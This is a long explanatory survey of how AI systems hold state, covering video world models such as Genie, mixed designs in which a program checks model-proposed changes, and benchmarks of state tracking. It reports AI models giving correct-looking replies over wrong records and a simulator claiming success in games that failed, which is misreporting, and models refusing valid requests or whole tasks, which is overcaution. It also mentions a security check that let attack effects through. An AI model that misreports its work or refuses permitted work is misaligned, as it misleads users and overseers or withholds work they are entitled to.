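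The gameplay came from VizDoom, a version of Doom for AI research, so NeuralOS copied behaviour that ordinary program code had produced. Programmers had already written the rules, and NeuralOS did not have to reimplement them. For an application that has never existed, someone would have to invent consistent demonstrations. This may be easier than programming when the application is a simple menu, but it would be hard for a bank's fee schedule.

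### Video worlds and "game engine 2.0"

NeuralOS imitates a screen that programmers designed. Video world models aim to be more open-ended. The user describes a place, and the model generates it frame by frame as the user moves through it. A *world model* is a system that learns to predict how an environment will change and how actions will affect it.

Google DeepMind announced the best-known example in August 2025. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that produces 24 pictures per second from a written description and responds to the user's movements as they happen. The user can also type an event, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character, while the world is running. Google's *Ask a Techspert* illustrates the appeal with a ball that starts to roll when a user bumps into it, "with no game engine running in the background".

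Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, called Genie 3 "game engine 2.0". Unreal Engine 5, a leading commercial engine, contains a vast amount of code for effects such as light, movement and collisions. Fan predicted that a network's learned weights would one day replace all this code, turning game controller input directly into video. Programmers would no longer have to work out how water reflects a lantern, because the network would have learned it from video.

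The argument is persuasive for the parts of an engine that produce the picture. Light and water are hard to describe in rules, there is plenty of video to learn from, and small errors rarely matter. But an engine also keeps track of facts such as the score, the inventory and whether the door is locked. These are easy to describe in rules, often don't appear in the picture, and are either right or wrong. A network could therefore produce the whole picture and still be a poor choice for keeping track of these facts.

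The memory of video worlds has improved quickly. In late 2024, Willison (2024) tried Oasis, a model that imitates the building game Minecraft, and found that it lost the player's location and generated a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down. Genie 3 stays largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. When a user turns back towards a building, the trees beside it are still there.

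Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency an emergent capability, meaning that it arose from training and wasn't built in. They argue that worlds generated picture by picture, as in Genie 3, are "far more dynamic and rich" than those produced by methods that keep a scene stable by storing an explicit three-dimensional model of it. They also acknowledge that errors tend to build up when each picture depends on the ones before, and that a session can last only a few minutes.

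Google opened Genie 3 to some paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). Its successor, Genie 4, appeared on 27 October and adds sound, including characters who speak to the user. Google opened it to subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026) and to developers a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

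Genie 4's published limits show that greater realism does not automatically bring a longer-lasting record. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports around a minute of continuous interaction, down from a few minutes in Genie 3. Visual details and object persistence can still drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around the scene. Clear text often appears only if the user included it in the original description. A shop sign or a counter showing 30 gold would therefore be an unreliable place to store state.

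*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples of state drift that viewers spotted in Google's footage. A square castle tower became round within seconds, and a motorcyclist who began without a helmet appeared to acquire one. These examples come from a few promotional clips and give no failure rate, but they show what state drift looks like in video. Google DeepMind acknowledges the problem.

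Google DeepMind also uses its Gemini models, which are separate from Genie 4's video model, to keep the simulation coherent. Popular AI reports that one of them analyzes the pictures, plans the next steps and checks whether they have happened. In a robotics experiment, another Gemini model plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text. As with the arithmetic in *Neural Computers*, a video model does better when a separate system works out what should happen and the video model draws it. This does not make Genie 4 an engine with fixed rules, because the system that checks the pictures is also a model.

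Some uses may not need a lasting record. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie researchers say they are thinking more of robotics and disaster simulation than of games. A robot practising picking up a cup needs the cup to fall as a real one would, but it can start in a new kitchen each time without any record of the last one. The researchers compare today's world models to the language models of 2021, so they expect large improvements.

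### A learned state apart from the pixels

Other researchers agree that a network should learn how the world works but doubt that a series of pictures is a good place to keep the world's state. PERSIST, a world model from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), keeps a learned three-dimensional state separate from the pixels. The model updates this state and draws the user's view from it. A tower behind the user stays in the state while out of sight, so the model can draw it again when the user turns round. Genie 3, by contrast, has to recover the tower from what it generated earlier.

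PERSIST brings back an engine's separation between state and observation, but not its written rules. In an engine, a programmer can store the fact that a door is locked and write a rule that only a certain key will open it, and another programmer can read, test and correct that rule. In PERSIST, a network has learned from examples how the state should change, so if the door opens when someone pushes it, there is no written rule that a programmer can check to see whether it should have.

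A separate learned state could stop a tower from changing shape when the player looks away, but it would not settle whether the player really found 50 gold yesterday.

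## Mixed designs in which the model writes and a program checks

In a mixed design, the model writes the consequences of an action as data, and a program checks them before they take effect. Suppose a player in a dungeon wants to spend 20 gold on opening a bakery there. An engine with no function for opening bakeries has to refuse. If the model holds the state, the bakery opens, but nothing guarantees that the 20 gold is deducted. A mixed design lets the model invent the bakery and write entries for a new building, its owner and the deduction of 20 gold. The program that checks these entries only needs to handle buildings, owners and gold, so its programmers didn't have to anticipate bakeries.

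Supporters of this design would let the model decide what happens, as long as it writes every change in a form that a program can check and reject.

### Plan, diff, validate, apply

Huang and colleagues describe one version in detail. Every turn in their game world goes through four steps, which they illustrate with a player who walks from the town square into a tavern.

In the **plan** step, a program collects the part of the record that matters for this turn, which here is the player's location and the two characters close enough to notice the player, a barkeep and a guard. The program then puts these facts into the model's prompt with the player's input, as in PAYADOR.

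In a **diff** design, the model replies with prose and a list of proposed changes (programmers call a list of differences between two versions a diff). Each change gives the field to alter, the operation and the new value. In the example, the prose describes a heavy oak door and a barkeep called Milo looking up from a glass, and the list has one entry, which sets `player.position` to `rusty_anchor_tavern`.

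**Validate.** A program tests each proposed change, written δ, against three conditions:

Valid(δ) = SchemaOK(δ) ∧ PermOK(δ, c) ∧ RuleOK(δ, R)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a change that fails any test is invalid. A *schema* lists the fields a record may contain and the type of value each can hold. The move passes this test because a position is a permitted field with a permitted value. The letter c stands for the permissions of whoever is acting, and players may change their own position. R is the set of game rules, which let anyone walk into a public tavern without a skill check.

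**Apply.** The program commits the changes that passed:

s' = Apply(s, {δ : Valid(δ)})

It then computes a *hash* of the new state, a short fingerprint that changes if even one coin in the record changes. The event log stores the change together with the hashes of the states before and after it. Anyone who rebuilds a state from the log can check it against the stored hash, although repeating the whole run would also require a recording of every model call. A hash can expose tampering, but it can't show whether a change was justified, because a state in which the player received 50 gold for no reason also has a valid hash.

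Only one component, the world-agent, may write to the record. Other models can specialise in combat or rules and propose changes, which the world-agent combines into one commit per turn. If part of the commit can't be saved, none of it takes effect. Without a single writer, two models could both read that the bakery had one loaf left and give it to different customers.

The formulas test changes one at a time and keep those that pass. If a player with 10 gold tries to open the 20-gold bakery, a program that followed the formulas literally would reject the payment but still commit the bakery. A developer would need to make the program treat the two changes as a transaction, so that it commits both or neither.

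The model also writes the prose and the changes in the same reply, before any check. If the tavern were closed and a rule rejected the move, the model would already have written Milo's greeting, and something would have to replace it. Huang and colleagues suspect that players will enjoy hearing about refusals because they make actions feel consequential, and plan to test this with players.

Their evidence so far is thin, as they acknowledge. They ran an informal three-month trial with about five testers, then searched the records of play for incidents that showed the system working. They found 15, but because they looked only for successes, these can't show how often the system fails. Nine involved several models sharing the work of a scene, and five involved stored facts returning to the prompt, such as a named entity that reappeared after sixteen turns. Only one illustrated the checked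 commits themselves.

Huang and colleagues also ran a small comparison of a model alone, the same model with the record in its prompt, and the full system, using another model as the judge. They used only one to three scenes and ran each once, so variation in the judge's scoring obscured any other differences. They therefore reported no effect size (an estimate of how much the system helps).

They concede that their rules are incomplete and that no program checks the prose. This is how the missing finger could move from one hand to the other during the 24-turn session. A field specifying which hand was missing the finger would have kept the record correct, but the model could still have described the wrong hand to the player.

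### A small language for spells

A developer can make checking easier by limiting what the model may write. *Real-Time World Crafting* (Drake and Dong, 2025) presents a game in which players describe magic spells in their own words and a model translates them into a small language of ready-made parts. For example, the request "A controllable wind pixie that warps me when I call" becomes a projectile that the player can steer, with the element "wind", a speed of 15 and no gravity, plus a button that teleports the player. Programmers wrote the code for all the parts, and the model only chose and combined them.

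A program checks that the format of the model's spell is correct, that every part exists and that the numbers are within range. If a number is missing, the program fills in a default. If the program can't use the spell at all, the spell has no effect.

Drake and Dong tested four models from 2025 with several styles of prompt. The game could use between 96% and 100% of the spells, depending on the model and prompt. In a second mode, where the model had to write ordered rules for how new materials behave, the figure was 76% to 100%. Part of this success came from the program's repairs.

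A spell can be usable and still differ from what the player wanted. The researchers had another model rate the results, and its ratings showed clear differences in quality between models whose spells nearly all ran. To check this judge, they made 40 flawed scripts with valid syntax by replacing parts of good ones at random or cutting them short.

In a pilot with six people, the median rating was 4 out of 5 both for capturing the player's idea and for following instructions. Players sometimes enjoyed a spell that the model had misread, which is a good reason to tolerate such errors in a game. Some players found it hard to tell what they could ask for.

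Drake and Dong tested only requests made in good faith. A player who wants to win might ask for the most damage at the lowest cost, and the combination could ruin the game even if each number is within range. They also point out that programmers no longer have to write every spell but still have to design a language rich enough to express them.

### Code first or model first

Designs that combine code and a model also differ in which one acts first. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, let the code settle the outcome before the model writes anything. They split the state into "physics", written S^φ, and "imagination", written S^ψ:

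S^φ_{t+1} = f_code(S^φ_t, a_t)

S^ψ_{t+1} ~ π(· | S^φ_{t+1})

In the first formula, ordinary code calculates the new physics from the current physics and the action a. The physics includes inventories, positions and whether a door is locked. In the second, the model π generates descriptions and dialogue to fit the result, so the state is engine-owned and the model supplies the content.

One of the seven demonstrations is a galaxy that players can explore. Code calculates each planet's type and dangers from its coordinates, and the model writes a mission briefing. If the model is unavailable, the program uses a template for the briefing, and the planet still exists.

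To keep a planet the same when a player returns, the program again hashes the coordinates into a number, which it uses to fix the random choices the model makes while writing. The same place should then produce the same text without anyone storing it. This depends on the model and prompt staying the same, so an upgrade could change the text for every planet. The demonstration also saves generated text in files, which is a safer way to preserve it.

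In two of the demonstrations, the model has some influence over the rules. After a fight in the card game AI Spire, a player can wish for a new card, such as a fireball that burns and freezes an enemy. The model sets the amount of burning and writes the card using effect codes the game already supports. In AI Alchemy, the model determines what happens when two materials meet for the first time, and the game saves the result as a rule. Feng and colleagues show that these systems run, but they don't measure how often the model produces an overpowered card or a silly reaction.

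*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for simulating groups of people in which a language model acts as game master. Each simulated person, also played by a model, states in plain English what they want to do. The game master uses this statement and the state of the world to determine what happens. It then determines what each person observes and how the event affects the *grounded variables*, quantities such as money or votes that the experimenter wants to track. A Python component stores the value of each variable and supplies it to the game master in words.

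Suppose Alice has 300 and tries to buy Bob's boat for 500. The game master should tell her that the action is invalid. But if the model fails to account for her balance and writes that she bought the boat, the sale enters the game master's memory before the money component updates. The component can keep her balance from going below zero, but the sale will remain in the game master's memory. A designer can reduce this risk by also running components before the event, when they can still prevent it.

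Concordia can also process several people's turns at the same time. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this is much faster but often causes inconsistencies, which a single writer is meant to prevent.

The later version of Concordia lets experimenters choose how to divide the work between code and a model. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* that each component of the game master can mix Python code with calls to a model. An experimenter studying a market, for example, can write strict code for payments and leave gossip to the model. Readers therefore can't infer much about who holds a simulation's state from the fact that it uses Concordia. The researchers also caution that no single scenario can serve every purpose equally well, since the flexibility that improves a story may spoil the consistency that a simulation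 needs.

### Checking the picture as well

A language model acting as game master can describe an event that the program never committed to its state, and a video model can draw one. *State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having code decide the outcome, a video model draw it, and another model inspect the result.

In one of their examples, a player tries to open a chest. A rule allows it only if the player has a key, which isn't visible on the screen. The program applies the rule and tells the video model what to show. A model that can interpret images then analyzes the clip and may propose visible details for the record. The program accepts a detail if it is well formed and compatible with the rules. If the clip shows the chest opening when the rule kept it shut, the program logs a drawing error and the chest stays shut.

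The test used 50 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair had the same opening picture and action but differed in a hidden fact, so they needed different endings. When the prompt gave only the rule, the best of eleven video models showed both correct endings in 32% of pairs. One of those models, MiniMax-H3, rose from 32% to 64% when the prompt also specified the endings, and to 92% with the full system. On a stricter test, where the wrong ending must not appear at any point in either clip, specifying the endings succeeded in 4% of pairs and the full system in 90%.

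This is good evidence that code can decide an outcome and a video model can then show it faithfully. It doesn't test whether the image-reading model proposes correct additions to the record. That part of the system still depends on the program rejecting incorrect ones.

### Well-formed changes that should not have happened

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a program can reject. In PatchBoard, several models work on a task by proposing changes to a shared record. A program applies each proposal to a temporary copy of the record. It commits the whole proposal only if the format is right, the model has permission to change those fields, and the resulting state satisfies the schema and any other registered conditions.

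The researchers inserted 200 faults of each type and measured how many contaminated the record. They compared PatchBoard with two simpler shared records, one plain and one structured.

| Inserted fault | Plain record | Structured record | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Change without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

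PatchBoard blocked all 600 faults of form or permission but accepted 43% of the false claims. A false claim can pass the checks if it is in the right format, in the right field, and from a model with permission to write there. The PatchBoard paper warns that a record with such an orderly history may give people false confidence.

The structure was still useful. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, PatchBoard completed 84.6% of 630 runs, compared with 61.6% for Flock and 30.8% for LangGraph, two other agent frameworks. The checks explain only part of the difference, because PatchBoard also shows each model only the part of the record it needs. Removing that feature reduced success about as much as removing the structured changes.

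More rules would catch some false or mistaken changes, but output can follow a schema and still be wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four open models 300 synthetic restaurant orders to turn into structured data. The strongest, GPT-OSS 120B, always followed the schema, but only 83.0% of its orders were correct when the prompt described the schema. When the provider's software enforced the schema, 81.3% were correct, a difference small enough to be chance.

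Li's strict scoring counted an order as wrong if the size was missing. GPT-OSS almost never accepted an order it should have stopped. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B also always followed the schema when the software enforced it, but got only 2% of the orders right and wrongly accepted an unsafe or unavailable order in 41.7% of cases. These rates would not apply to the best models of late 2026. The individual mistakes are more informative because they need different remedies.

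Qwen3, another of the models, accepted a customer's order for a burger with pineapple, although pineapple wasn't on the menu. A program could catch this error by checking the order against the menu.

Another customer said, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries", and Qwen3 accepted that order too. A program could compare the sauce's ingredients with the customer's restrictions, but it would usually get the restrictions from the model. If the model left dairy out of the order data, the program would compare the cheese with an empty list and find no conflict. Li found that nearly 5% of all outputs had errors in recording allergies.

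A third customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen3 ordered avocado in both. Neither a rule about the menu nor an engine would catch this, because two bowls with avocado is a valid order. The mistake is detectable only from the customer's sentence, so either another model has to compare the order with that sentence or the customer has to read the order before confirming it.

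Newer models have also had trouble filling in correct values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models, with reasoning turned off where possible, could extract facts from text into a fixed format. GPT-5.4 followed the format 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the expected answers exactly. The best exact-match score for any model was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. Some mismatches were harmless, such as "United States" where the expected answer was "American". A format check would pass both these and the real errors.

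The same limit applies to security checks made just before a commit. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a test in which one such check allowed all 700 legitimate actions but let through invalid effects in 25% of the attack cases, because the effects broke rules the check did not cover.

When a check fails, the right response depends on how much harm a wrong value could do. Drake and Dong's game can safely fill in a missing speed for a fireball. Li advises against automatically repairing safety-critical fields such as allergies and says the system should ask the customer instead.

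In some of these systems, a model also writes the rules. In PatchBoard, a model designs the schema, permissions and workflow for each task, and a program mainly checks that the design is in the right format. In *State World Models*, a coding agent writes the rules before play begins. If the agent left out the requirement for a key to the chest, the code could still be valid, and the program would open the chest for every player who tried.

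## How accurately language models keep track of state

Suppose a player with 30 gold buys a rope for 10. If the model holds the state, it has to work out that the player now has 20 gold and a rope, then use that result for the rest of the session. In a mixed design, the model still has to calculate the new balance. Supporters of engines expect models to get such updates wrong too often to be reliable. Supporters of model-held state reply that errors are becoming less common and that training can remove most of them.

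Researchers can test how accurately a language model tracks state when an ordinary program can compute the correct answer. They ask the model to predict what the program will do, then run the program and compare the results. They can test predictions of a bank balance this way, but not what happens when a player opens a bakery in a dungeon, because no rule defines the correct outcome.

### GPT-4 and the running tap

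In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) published what they describe as the first measurement of this kind. They recorded 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games about everyday and scientific tasks, and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. In each test, GPT-4 received the true current state, the player's action and usually the game's rules, and had to predict the next state.

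When something in the game should have changed, GPT-4 got the new state right at most 59.9% of the time. It predicted up to 77.1% of the direct effects of actions, but no more than 49.7% of the effects that followed from them. For example, if a player turns on a tap above a cup, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the effect that follows is that the cup fills with water. GPT-4's errors clustered in properties such as temperature, which require arithmetic or scientific knowledge to predict.

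Wang and colleagues also compared two output formats. With rules written by a person, GPT-4 scored 59.9% on real changes when it wrote out the full state and 51.6% when it listed only the differences. The list did better when nothing should change, with 73.9% against 63.5%. Mixed designs often use lists of differences because a program can check them easily, but GPT-4 was less accurate on real changes in that format.

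Four of the researchers tried the task themselves on five games where GPT-4 had done poorly. They averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

### Seven models with the code in front of them

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without requiring them to remember anything. Its 400 samples came from 167 simulated environments, such as a phone authentication service and a system for managing investment funds. For each sample, the model received the complete record, a tool call and the tool's code, and wrote the tool's reply and a list of changes to the record. A program applied the changes to the old record and checked whether the result was identical to the record the real code had produced.

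The seven models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7, all with reasoning turned off. When the record should not have changed, because the call failed or only read data, the models left it correct in 97 to 100% of cases. When it should have changed, their accuracy ranged from 10% for DeepSeek to 23% for Qwen.

A model can score well on the unchanged cases by listing no changes, so the cases with changes show whether it can follow the code. Liu and colleagues also made a larger set, with 100 samples for each number of changes from 0 to 12.

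| Changes the code makes | Correct records, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 4 | 11–19% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

The partial recovery at seven changes shows that the number of changes is only part of the difficulty. The researchers found repetition in the large updates that models got right in the original set. For example, blocking ten consecutive days in a booking calendar takes ten changes that all follow one pattern. Five changes are harder than these ten if the model has to derive each value separately.

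Turning reasoning on barely raised the scores on state-changing samples, to between 19% and 25%. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on 6,230 samples from other environments. It scored 45.3% on the whole benchmark, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven models, but only 2% on samples with five changes.

Some models contradicted the record they had just received. In one sample, the record listed a task as "in progress" and the call marked it as complete. DeepSeek replied that the task was already complete, Gemini that it was waiting for another task, and MiniMax that it did not exist. In another sample, GPT-5.4, Gemini and GLM-5 rejected valid wildlife sightings on the grounds that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. Unlike the game masters described earlier, which tended to give players too much, these models refused things that the rules allowed. A model working as a validator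 could make the same mistake.

### A correct reply over a wrong record

The tool `verify_otp` checks a one-time passcode that a user enters. In one EnvSimBench sample, running its code makes five changes: it sets a "verified" flag, stores the time, updates the record of attempts, marks the passcode as used and updates the session.

Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right reply, but none produced the right record. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 made the same three changes and left out the verified flag and the time. If one of them were running the service, it would tell the user that the passcode had worked while the record still showed the user as unverified. The next tool to check that flag might reject the user, and nothing in the conversation would explain why. Qwen updated all five fields, but its time was 34 seconds off. GPT-5.4 changed nothing and also got the reply wrong, which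 would make the error easier to notice.

Such silent errors were common. Liu and colleagues report that, on samples with three or more changes, 50 to 64% of the failures by DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini came with a correct reply. That range may be too low, because their breakdown by number of changes implies about three-quarters for GLM-5.

Claude and MiniMax made fewer silent errors by this measure, mainly because they often left out the formatting around the reply, which the test counted as a wrong reply. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could make the two models safer, since a mismatched reply can serve as a warning. But most of these warnings would be false alarms, because on calls that should fail, Claude's reply matched only 15% of the time even though its record was right every time.

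The models were especially likely to leave out new entries. In failed samples that involved three or more changes and required a new entry, they omitted it 68 to 79% of the time. One example is the log entry that a tool should create when somebody returns equipment. Yesterday's missing purse of gold is another.

The scoring was strict because a record with one wrong field counted the same as one with five. It was also sometimes unfair, because no model could know values such as the exact clock time at which a program would run. Such values appear in 23 to 28% of the failures on samples with three or more changes, but they don't explain the low scores. GPT-5.4 got 48 of 250 of these samples right (19%), and excluding every failure that involved such a value would raise this only to about 25%.

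Some of the groups are also small, with only 20 failed calls in the original set and as few as four samples for some of the highest numbers of changes. All seven models now have stronger successors. The test measures an ability that model-held state depends on, but it does not imitate a sensible product, because a developer who has the tool's code would run that code.

### Models from the second half of 2026

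*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them released since July 2026, with the general-purpose ones on high reasoning settings. Its 1,632 tasks cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. In each task, the model reads a history of actions and responses and predicts the response to one more action. It has to work out the current state from the history alone, as it would in a system without a separate record of that state.

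OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.57%, and Grok 4.6 scored 28.13%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved. The average score was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and 5.1% when the action also changed something not named in it, such as when turning on a tap fills a cup. Astra scored 76% and 34% in the same two cases.

The ranking counted refusals as failures, which lowered the scores of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26% but refused 41% of the tasks, and nearly all the refusals by Claude models came from safeguards against cyberattacks. It was right on about 45% of the tasks it answered, which is close to Astra's overall score, although the tasks Opus refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

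Saban and colleagues read 22 of the tasks closely and found that the models differed mostly in the hidden state they tracked, and much less in how they applied the rules. In one task, a request needs enough weighted votes to pass. The weights depend on a number called the capability, which changes 49 times over 720 turns and never appears in the text. Astra worked out the correct value, 89, and allowed the first request. Grok arrived at 262 and applied the rules correctly to that value, calculating the weights, concluding that the resource was suspended, and denying the request.

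Grok's arithmetic was correct, but an engine would have stored the value 89. Astra solved 56 of the 76 tasks of this type, while the other 19 models together succeeded in 0.3% of their attempts. Supporters of model-held state can fairly cite this large improvement within one generation of models.

The average score fell from 42% to 11% when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back, but this drop may reflect differences between the tasks rather than forgetting. The tasks with long histories often required long answers in which a single wrong value meant failure. Among tasks from the same generator, the gap disappeared. Actions that changed nothing were no harder to predict after a long history than after a short one. For the longest histories, the effect of distance cannot be separated from that of difficulty, because the generators that produced them made no short ones.

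### Training a model on one world

In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues give the best evidence for letting a model keep the state. They trained two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of recorded sessions from text environments. After training on 40,000 sessions of ALFWorld, the simulated household, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the exact next response 99.87% of the time. On SciWorld, a set of science tasks, it scored 98.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model with three examples in its prompt, scored 77% on ALFWorld and 73% on SciWorld.

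Li and colleagues then tested whole sessions. An agent played inside the simulator, and the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's success rate when it played in the real environment from the start:

consistency ratio = success on replay / success in the real environment

With GPT-5 as the agent in ALFWorld, for example, the replays succeeded 86.67% of the time and direct play 91%, a ratio of 0.95. The table shows averages over seven agents for the simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B.

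| Environment | Exact next response | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The simulator does better over whole sessions in TextWorld than its exact score suggests because the same state can have several correct descriptions. It does worse in WebShop because it has to invent search results, which can vary endlessly. When the researchers started one agent's sessions from real search results, that agent's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

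The ratio shows whether a plan that worked in the simulator also worked outside it, but not whether the simulator tracked every fact correctly along the way. It can exceed 1, and did for some agents. In TextWorld, the simulator also made silent errors about the outcome of whole games. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it reported success in every game, but only 69% succeeded when the same actions were replayed outside the simulator.

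The small household simulator reached 99%, while seven much larger models scored 10 to 23% in EnvSimBench. This is partly because the tests measure different things, and predicting the next message is easier than getting every field of a record right. The rest of the gap comes from training. The household simulator was trained on thousands of sessions from the world it was imitating, while the larger models were using each tool for the first time. The simulator also handled rooms and layouts absent from its training data, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

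Training therefore works well for a single, orderly world, but the recorded sessions came from a program that already ran that world correctly. A shop with working code gains little by replacing it with a model that is right 99% of the time. If a builder has no code yet, a model could write the rules once for an ordinary computer to run.

### How errors accumulate

If a model updates the state correctly with probability p on each turn, and errors on different turns are independent, it gets n turns in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per turn, the chance of completing 100 turns without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

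| Accuracy per turn | Error-free after 10 turns | After 100 turns | After 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a model makes a tenth as many errors per turn, sessions can run about ten times as long with the same risk of an error. At the 99.87% accuracy for household tasks, about 88% of 100-turn sessions would be free of error. Wang and colleagues did the same calculation for GPT-4's 59.9% accuracy and found that fewer than 1% of sessions would get through ten steps without an error.

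An early error does more harm than a late one because later turns build on it. Suppose a model updates the state correctly on 99% of turns, and an error such as a wrong balance lasts until the session ends. In a 100-turn session, the state would be wrong on about 37 turns on average. If something restored the correct state after each turn, the average would be one.

Real errors are not independent, and a calculation that assumes they are can be too pessimistic, because some errors are harmless and a player may notice and correct others. It can also be too optimistic, because a model that has made mistakes may go on to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's chat history to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the model made in later turns. Larger models had the same problem,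 but versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable regardless of how many errors the history contained.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) measured accumulation in small programs, including a bank ledger, a shopping cart and a rate limiter, which refuses requests from anyone who makes too many. The model receives the code, some earlier calls with their responses, and one change to the code or the stored data. It then predicts the responses to 40 more calls.

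In one scenario, the alteration makes the rate limiter reject any request for an amount of 1. Call 8 is such a request, so it fails. Call 9 is for 3 and succeeds, but the counter is now 3 instead of the 4 it would have been if call 8 had succeeded. A model that misses the rejection at call 8 is likely to get call 9 wrong too.

Zhang tested four models from the first half of 2026 and scored them on the responses that the alteration affected. The models got 54 to 62% right when they could see the correct responses to recent calls, and 25 to 33% when they saw their own earlier predictions instead. In a typical run on their own predictions, the first error came at the second or third call. DeepSeek V4-Flash predicted all 40 responses correctly in 1.2% of the scenarios, and the other three models never did.

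Reasoning helped here, unlike in EnvSimBench. It raised DeepSeek's score from 62% to 81% when the correct answers were visible. When the prompt left out the earlier future calls, the score rose only from 25% to 35%, so reasoning improved the individual steps but did not make up for the missing history.

The models were much better at predicting whether a call would succeed than what it would return. Even when they relied on their own predictions, they correctly predicted success or failure 69 to 88% of the time. A developer who tests only for success would therefore miss many wrong balances and counters.

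### When the true state breaks the chain

An engine can put the correct state into the prompt on every turn, as PAYADOR does. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much this helps. They asked eight recent models to predict how small simulated worlds would develop, while an engine kept the real state. Their score runs from 0 to 1. It rewards a model for naming the right fields and their new values, and penalizes missing or invented changes.

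| What the model received | Score early in the session | Score late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Full rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Brief descriptions, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Brief descriptions, true changes after each step | 0.43 | 0.39 |

When the models received the true state as feedback, their accuracy hardly declined. The comparison is imperfect because the model also controlled a character in the version with feedback. The scores also stayed low. The true state keeps earlier errors from affecting new predictions, but the model can still make a new error on every turn.

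In a second part of the study, the models read a story in instalments and had to make its events happen in the world through tool calls. Only the engine could write the state, but the models could query it at any time. The engine checked that each change was well formed but not that it made sense.

The researchers give the example of a courier who brings a card to a guard, who uses it to open a gate. A model can end with the gate open, as the story requires, without the courier ever handing over the card. Most models did worst on requirements about cause and effect. On average, the models met 68% of these requirements when the world came with ready-made objects and abilities, and 36% when they had only a map and had to build the rest. Another language model judged which events had taken place, so these figures include its mistakes.

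A correct record helps only with what it contains, and only until a wrong value is saved to it. It would not have helped with the missing finger in Huang and colleagues' game, which no field covered.

Suppose a player with 30 gold buys a 10-gold rope, and the model in a mixed design charges 15. The validator checks only for negative balances, so it commits the new balance of 15. On the next turn, the program puts 15 into the prompt as the true state, and the model may calculate correctly from that wrong balance for the rest of the session. With an engine, the model would have called `buy(rope)`, and the code would have stored 20.

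## How agent frameworks and transaction systems save, commit and undo changes

After a validator commits a balance of 15 gold instead of 20, someone has to find the mistake and reverse it. Reversing it is easy in a game if the program kept the old balance. It is harder for an agent that books travel, because its changes go into airline and hotel databases, and other people may act on them before anyone notices the mistake.

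Most software for running agents can save its work and return to an earlier point, but a developer needs to know which records it saves. An agent that books a trip produces three kinds:

- The *conversation* is the text that the user and the model have exchanged, such as "I have booked your flight".
- The *progress of the task* shows which steps the agent has finished and which remain.
- The *business record* is the airline's own entry for the booking.

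The business record is the authoritative state. For example, a passenger cannot board if the airline has no record of the booking, even if the conversation contains a confirmation. A booking made today also stays in the airline's records if the developer restores yesterday's conversation and progress.

### Saving the progress of a task

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents a task as a graph in which each node is a step, such as a model call or a payment. LangChain's *Checkpointers* describes a component that saves a snapshot, or *checkpoint*, after each round of steps. A graph with two steps in a row leaves four checkpoints: one empty, one with the user's input, and one after each step. Each checkpoint belongs to a *thread*, which usually corresponds to one conversation. The checkpoints hold whatever the developer puts into the graph's state, usually the messages and some variables,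 so LangGraph tends to save the conversation and the task's progress together. LangChain provides a separate store for data that several threads share, such as a user's preferences.

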